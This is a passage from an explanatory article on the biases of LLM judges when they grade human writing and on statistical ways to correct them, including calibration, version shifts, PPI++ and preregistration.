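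*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared about 9,000 human-written ICLR reviews with the same number written entirely by AI. The average score was 4.13 in the human-written reviews and 4.43 in the AI-written ones. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI and may have used it more for certain papers.

By contrast, Sunkavalli and Kucia et al. both found that judges are often too harsh on student essays. This may be because student essays contain visible mistakes, while an AI-assisted business plan is fluent and has all the expected parts, so it seems to fit a vague description of top-level work.

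An official answer helps where one exists, as in Lin's experiment. For a plan or memo, the description of the top level can require something that a merely competent document won't have. Researchers should try that description on a few documents before the study, including one that deserves a middling score.

### Compressed scores

Compression, in which weak documents score too high and strong ones too low, resembles what testing specialists call central tendency. Jiao and colleagues look for it with a fit index that compares the variation in a grader's scores with the variation a statistical model predicts. The expected value is 1, and a value below 0.7 suggests that the grader gives good and bad work scores that are too close together.

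Sunkavalli's judges appeared to compress the scale severely on the Portuguese essays, but regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern and can produce it even with a perfect judge.

Suppose every essay deserves 600 points, but random errors lead a rater to give half of them 500 and the other half 700. A perfect judge gives them all 600. If we sort the essays by the rater's scores, the judge seems 100 points too generous to the lower-scored half and 100 points too harsh on the higher-scored half. A second rater whose errors are unrelated to the first's would average 600 on both halves, so comparing the judge with that rater would remove the false pattern.

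When Sunkavalli made this comparison on the English essays, the size of the effect varied widely:

- On one topic, the typical judge marked strong essays down relative to weak ones by 0.72 points on a scale spanning 5 points.
- On a second, the figure was 3.28 points on a scale spanning 12.
- On a third, there was no compression.
- On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the pattern reversed, and strong essays gained 2.04 points on a scale spanning 25.

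All 11 judges compressed the scale on the first two topics, so the effect is real there, but it depends on the task. The compression measured on the Portuguese essays is best treated as an upper limit.

Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores leaves their spread unchanged, so it can't correct compression. A linear adjustment also stretches the scores until their spread matches that of the human scores. Sunkavalli compared the two methods on the Portuguese essays, using 100 human-scored essays to set each adjustment. The typical error on other essays was 191 points without any adjustment, 160 after subtracting a constant and 154 after a linear adjustment. The last two results are too close to distinguish statistically. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse than either, at 178, probably because 100 essays were too few for it.

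### Halo

A halo effect makes the scores on separate criteria too similar, but similar scores alone don't prove it, since someone who writes clearly may also argue well. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then measured halo as the correlation that remained between criteria.

The preregistered test compared judges scoring the Portuguese essays with human raters scoring two sets of English essays. Halo averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the raters, a gap of 0.116 that barely exceeded the preregistered margin of 0.10. But the essays, languages and criteria were all different. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the raters, and the result reversed:

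| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.26 (average) | 0.15 (average) |
| First English set, same criteria | 0.19 (median) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set, same criteria | 0.37 (median) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the worse of the two raters on either set. The matched comparison is fairer but not conclusive, because Sunkavalli added it only after seeing the first result and the measure is very sensitive to the analysis. The same raters' halo was between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and there is so far no good evidence that judges show more halo than trained people.

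There is better evidence for the remedy, which is to score each criterion in a separate request. When six of the cheaper judges did this, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. Almog and colleagues also chose separate requests, because they noticed while testing their prompts that ChatGPT sometimes gave several criteria the same score with the same justification. Separate requests are worth the extra cost when researchers draw conclusions about individual criteria, such as whether training improved analysis but not presentation. Halo is less of a concern if only the total score matters.

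### Order effects

An order effect occurs when a score depends on where a document or criterion appears in the request. Early studies of judges that compared two answers found a strong preference for one position, but in Soumik's newer tests that preference was at most 0.04, far smaller than the style preferences.

The order of documents can affect their scores when several share a request, as in the Argentine regrading that ranked replies in groups of ten. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the documents and grading them again. Grading each document in its own request rules this out.

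There is much less evidence about the order of criteria. Liao and colleagues found that judges became more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list, but they varied the number of rules, not their order. To test for an order effect, a researcher could reverse the order of the criteria for about 50 documents and compare the change in scores with the normal difference between two runs in the same order. Keeping one order throughout a study is easier, and should stop any order effect from favouring one group.

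### When writers know that a model will grade them

The choice of grader can also change what people write. Almog and colleagues paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They told about half the workers that a person would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. All the workers knew the captions would be graded on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, and they earned an extra $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded every caption.

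| | Expected a person | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' average grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time, and pasted in text twice as often. ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades, while human graders gave them slightly higher ones. The human grades were lower only after the researchers adjusted for length. Human grades rose by about 1 point with each extra 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters these people wrote should have added about 0.22 points, but the actual gain was 0.10.

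Adjusting for length is questionable because the extra length was a result of the experiment, and an employer who wants detailed captions might be happy with the longer ones. "More but worse" fairly describes ChatGPT's grades, but for the human grades it means only that the captions were worse than others of the same length.

Bonuses depended on rank, so expecting ChatGPT to be lenient gave workers no reason to try less hard. They may have cared less about its assessment than about a person's. Workers with a human grader said a high score would make them happier, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 4.09 for those graded by ChatGPT.

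Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the graduate students, so many organisations will be tempted to switch. If they announce the change, people may write differently. Organisations should therefore check the model again on work written after the announcement, even if it graded older documents well. In an experiment, researchers should tell every group the same thing about who will grade the work.

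## Drawing conclusions from the grades

An error in a judge's scores can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another:

| Error | Ranking documents | Comparing two groups | Deciding what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same severity for every document | No effect | Cancels out | Moves documents across the mark |
| Compressed scores | Creates ties | Shrinks the difference | Matters if the mark is high or low |
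| Preference for length | Longer documents rise | Creates a false difference if lengths differ | Longer documents pass more easily |
| Chance | Reorders similar documents | Averages out over many documents | Causes wrong verdicts near the mark |

### The algebra of a comparison

Suppose a judge's scores follow this formula:

score = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × length + noise

Here *a* is the judge's general leniency, *b* is the number of points it gives for one point of real quality, and *c* is the number of points it gives for each extra word, whatever the word adds. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives:

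difference in scores = *b* × difference in quality + *c* × difference in length + remaining noise

Leniency cancels out because it is the same in both groups. If *b* is 0.6, a real improvement of 2 points appears as 1.2. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which partly undoes this shrinkage because compression reduces the standard deviation too.

A preference for length is worse because it can create a difference in grades where there is none in quality. If the judge gives half a point per 100 words and one group writes 300 words more, that group scores 1.5 points higher even when the documents are equally good. If the group with the shorter documents is really 2 points better and *b* is 0.6, its advantage shrinks to 1.2 points, and the preference for length then leaves it 0.3 points behind.

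A larger study makes this problem harder to notice. If the standard deviation is 4 points, a false difference of 1.5 points would usually not be statistically significant with 25 documents per group, but it usually would be with 100.

Leniency cancels only if the judge is equally lenient to both groups. A judge that gives higher grades to AI-like wording has a different *a* for each group when only one group used AI. The same happens if one version of a model grades the control group in March and a newer version grades the treatment group in June.

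### When to control for length

The usual remedy for length bias is a regression that compares documents of the same length. It estimates how much scores rise with each extra word and subtracts the effect of length from the difference between groups. But longer documents may also contain more good material, and the regression removes the credit for that too.

Suppose the treatment group writes 300 more words and scores 2 points higher, and scores within each group rise by 0.5 points per 100 words. Adjusting for length cuts the estimated effect to 0.5 points. If a padding test shows that empty text adds 0.1 points per 100 words, the grader's bias toward length accounts for 0.3 of the 2 points, and the better estimate is 1.7.

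At Gap, adjusting for length in a regression cut the estimated effect of the meeting protocol by a third. Farach and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that operates through another variable and the part that doesn't. Length accounted for 32.6% of the effect in that analysis, which is close to the regression result and has the same limitation.

When a grader rewards length, a second measure that doesn't can help. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers suppressed signals linked to empathy inside Gemma, an open model, and scored its replies. GPT-4o's scores for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points, but its scores also rose by 0.0067 points with each additional word. With length and prompt held fixed, the drop was 0.13 points and no longer statistically significant. A classifier that didn't reward length still showed a drop after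 the same adjustment, so the paper based its main claim on the classifier.

Controlling for length makes most sense when the extra words have nothing to do with quality, for example because one group used a template with a long standard introduction, and little sense when a course teaches people to discuss three risks instead of one. The true effect doesn't necessarily lie between the adjusted and unadjusted results. Because the treatment itself affected how much people wrote, comparing only documents of equal length can match a careful writer in one group with a rambling one in the other. Setting a word limit for everyone before the study avoids most of these problems.

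### Pass marks and calibration

Calibration uses human-scored documents to bring a judge's scores closer to the human scale. The simplest method, subtracting the judge's average error, cut the typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points out of 1,000 to 160 when Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays. Far fewer essays did nearly as well, with an error of 167 points after 10 and 162 after 30. These figures closely fit a simple formula for *n* calibration essays:

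typical error = 159.5 × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Even an unlimited number of essays would leave an error of about 160 points, because subtracting a constant doesn't remove the judge's essay-specific errors or the errors in the human scores.

Sunkavalli also set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges. These are shares of all the essays:

| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total |
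|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Calibration with 100 essays | 10% | 16% | 26% |

The number of wrong passes rose because calibration raised every score, even for essays that deserved to fail. Before calibration, the judge passed very few essays, so it made few wrong passes. The total number of wrong results fell by more than half, but a quarter of the essays still had the wrong result, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

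The human scores for these essays are only a rough standard, which may inflate the error. But two trained raters scored one set of English essays. Measured against the second rater's scores, the uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays in that set, while the first rater wrongly failed 4%.

A school that considers wrong failures worse than wrong passes can lower the judge's pass mark, though more essays will then pass wrongly. It can also have a teacher read every essay scored near the mark, but because the typical error is 160 points, that range covers much of the scale.

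Sending a human grader only the essays that the judge grades inconsistently is cheaper but less effective. Deng and colleagues had the judge grade short science answers ten times each and withheld those without a clear majority grade. As the judge's share of the grading fell from 98.2% to 85.6%, its accuracy in marking answers correct or incorrect rose only from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five labels instead of two, accuracy was only 64.1% even after they withheld almost half of the answers.

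Calibration also has to match the task. When Sunkavalli replaced five separate scores with a single overall score for the same essays, the judges' severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. A correction based on one rubric may make scores from another rubric worse. Severity can vary with quality, so it's sensible to include plenty of calibration documents close to the pass mark.

### When the model changes

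A new version of a judge may need to be recalibrated. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that their average scores differed by 19 to 133 points, with the newer model higher in some pairs and lower in others. Claude Sonnet's scores rose by 45 points with version 4.5, then fell by 133 with version 4.6.

A school that switched its grading from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see a large apparent decline in writing even if its pupils wrote equally well. In a simulation, calibrating each version separately on 100 essays removed this decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of cases.

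A researcher can notice a change by regrading a fixed set of essays whenever the version changes. Twenty essays are usually enough to detect a shift. Comparing the scores directly works better than watching for a change in weighted kappa, which detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays and doesn't show the shift's direction.

A shift in the average is the easiest change to repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score proposals for machine-learning research, and found three different kinds of change:

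| New version | What changed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | Mostly the average, which rose by 0.33 standard deviations | Calibrate |
| Gemma 4 | Harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, with many changes in order | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use it |

Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote specific reasons for each proposal and could list faults, so someone who read only its comments would probably have missed the problem. The collapse didn't occur when the model reviewed code.

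Changing the model version can affect rankings even when the shift in the average is easy to correct. With the new version of each model, 37% of the top 30% of proposals changed for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this was chance, since grading again with the same version also changes the selection. For Qwen, the new version added only about 12 percentage points to the turnover expected from chance.

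Zhang and Yang propose running a test of about 200 requests before adopting a new model version. It checks whether the scores still separate good work from bad, then whether the ranking has changed, and finally whether the average score has moved. On 48 proposals, the test correctly identified the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as a shift that calibration could reduce. But it underestimated the shift, which was 0.45 standard deviations on those proposals and 0.73 on a larger set. After calibration, the two versions still placed 19% of proposals on opposite sides of the threshold, down from 33%.

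An experimenter can avoid most of this by grading all the documents within a few days, in random order, with one dated version of the model. If the company withdraws that version partway through, it is safest to grade everything again with the replacement.

### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes nobody needs a verdict on each document, only the share that meets a criterion. Correcting that share is easier than correcting individual verdicts. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of documents meeting the criterion that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of the others that it fails:

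true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 60% of plans and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the estimated true pass rate is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 57%.

The correction is small here because the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel. If only 20% of plans met the criterion, the same judge would pass 90% of those and 20% of the rest, for an observed rate of 34%. That would be 14 points too high, compared with 3 points for the current set of plans.

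Researchers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human verdicts, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human verdicts, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals that treated the judge's verdicts as correct almost never contained it.

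The paper also gives an example in which about 200 human verdicts are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, partly because the estimated true rate is zero and the interval can't extend below that. For the plans with an estimated rate of 57%, the same formula requires about 370 human verdicts for an interval of that width, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Grading a random sample of plans without the judge would take about as many, so the judge would save almost no human grading.

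### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, makes better use of the same human grades. It combines a judge's scores for many documents with human scores for a random sample of them:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other documents − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose raters give 50 randomly chosen plans an average of 10.5. The judge gives those plans an average of 14.5 and the remaining plans 14.0. The sample was apparently half a point better than the rest, so with λ at 1 the estimate is 10.5 − 0.5 = 10.0. The judge's leniency of 4 points does not affect the estimate because it appears in both of the judge's averages.

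λ controls how much the judge's scores count. At 0, the estimate uses only the human scores. An improved version of the method, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, and it comes out near 0 when the judge's scores are nearly unrelated to the human ones.

To see the gain, suppose the judge in the earlier example passes or fails 600 plans and people grade a random 100 of them. These are approximate 95% intervals around the true rate of 57%:

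| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±10 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±11 points |
| PPI++ | ±7 points |

With PPI++, the judge's verdicts improve the precision of the estimate as much as about 70 extra human verdicts would. The improvement depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's grades and people's. When the judge has graded a very large number of documents, each human grade provides as much information as 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²) human grades would without the judge. That is 2.8 grades at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.3 at 0.5.

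In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot replies. If each side won about half the time, adding verdicts with that level of agreement would help only about as much as collecting 15% more human verdicts. The paper therefore uses a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 will agree with people, and includes the model's verdicts only there.

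The two corrections rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-graded documents are representative of those in the study. The sensitivity and specificity formula can use human-graded documents with a different pass rate, perhaps from last year, but the judge must make errors at the same rates on both sets. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier results don't affect which items people grade. Researchers who have people grade the documents that judges disagree about need a version that accounts for this selection.

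### Correcting a comparison between groups

When a judge grades a yes/no criterion with the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, its errors shrink any real difference between the groups' pass rates but can't create one. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the measured difference is 70% of the real one. Even a small difference in sensitivity or specificity between the groups can distort the comparison much more.

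*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the true pass rate by 2 percentage points, to 65%. The judge would normally show a gain of 1.7 points. But if the judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise good output from the new version, the measured pass rate is 1.95 points lower, and the improvement appears as a decline of 0.25 points.

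*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
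|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with one shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with a separate set for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same calibration set for both models made the error worse, because the formula applied the same error rates to both and then magnified the result. PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but overestimated the lead threefold. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group, along with the difference between groups. If a group's value is near zero, the judge can hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones in that group, and no formula can correct for this.

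In an experiment, people should therefore grade a random sample from each group. This can take a lot of grading. If the gap between human and judge scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, 50 human-graded plans per group still leave an uncertainty of ±1.2 points in the difference between the judge's average errors in the two groups. Skipping this step gives a narrower interval only by assuming that the judge's average error is the same in both groups.

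### Choosing the judge after seeing the results

Researchers can usually choose among several models, prompts, rubrics and ways of combining scores. If they grade the documents in many ways and report only the one that gives the result they want, none of the corrections above will make the conclusion valid.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much freedom this gives. They used 18 models, with at least five prompts each, to label texts from 21 social-science datasets, then tested 2,361 hypotheses. In one task, the models labelled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher can use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos were further right than Labour ones.

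For 94.4% of hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

The high figures are partly due to the number of attempts. Ninety independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist would produce at least one significant result 99% of the time. But a dishonest or merely hopeful researcher can make that many attempts, and a reader who sees only the final one can't tell that there were others. Even with only the seven best models to choose from, a researcher could still find a false effect for 69.7% of hypotheses.

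An honest researcher who picked a model and prompt at random would still have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models, which included GPT-4o. The rate may be quite different for current judges, because these models are old and labelling a sentence is different from grading a plan. Statistical corrections reduced false positives, in some cases to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. That is a real drawback, though the uncorrected analyses found more effects partly because they understated the uncertainty.

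The best remedy is to preregister the grading, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. For a study that uses a judge, the plan should specify:

- the rubric, the full prompt and the dated version of the model, with a replacement in case the company withdraws it
- the number of runs, how to combine them and what to do with failed requests
- the main outcome, including any cut-off and any adjustment for length
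- how many documents people will grade, how the researchers will choose them and which correction they will apply

The plan can include several judges, provided the study names the main one in advance and reports the results from all of them.

The Gap study was not preregistered, and its second task shows why that matters. The average scores of people with and without the "thought partner" training didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.22). After finding that 68% of responses had full marks, the researchers compared the share of perfect scores in each group instead. It was 77.0% with the training and 61.8% without it, a significant difference (*p* = 0.022). With a cut-off of 17 out of 20, the difference was no longer significant. Farach and colleagues disclose all this and rightly call the result exploratory.

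Even a preregistered plan can leave room for choice. Sunkavalli predicted that the best judge would be as accurate as a second trained rater, but didn't specify on how many of the four sets of English essays. The best judge was that accurate on one set. Sunkavalli disclosed the ambiguity and counted the prediction as a failure, but a more generous researcher could have claimed a success.

If a problem such as too many top scores appears only in the main study, researchers can hide which group each document came from before they revise the rubric. They should then publish the change and regrade everything before anyone looks at the difference between groups.
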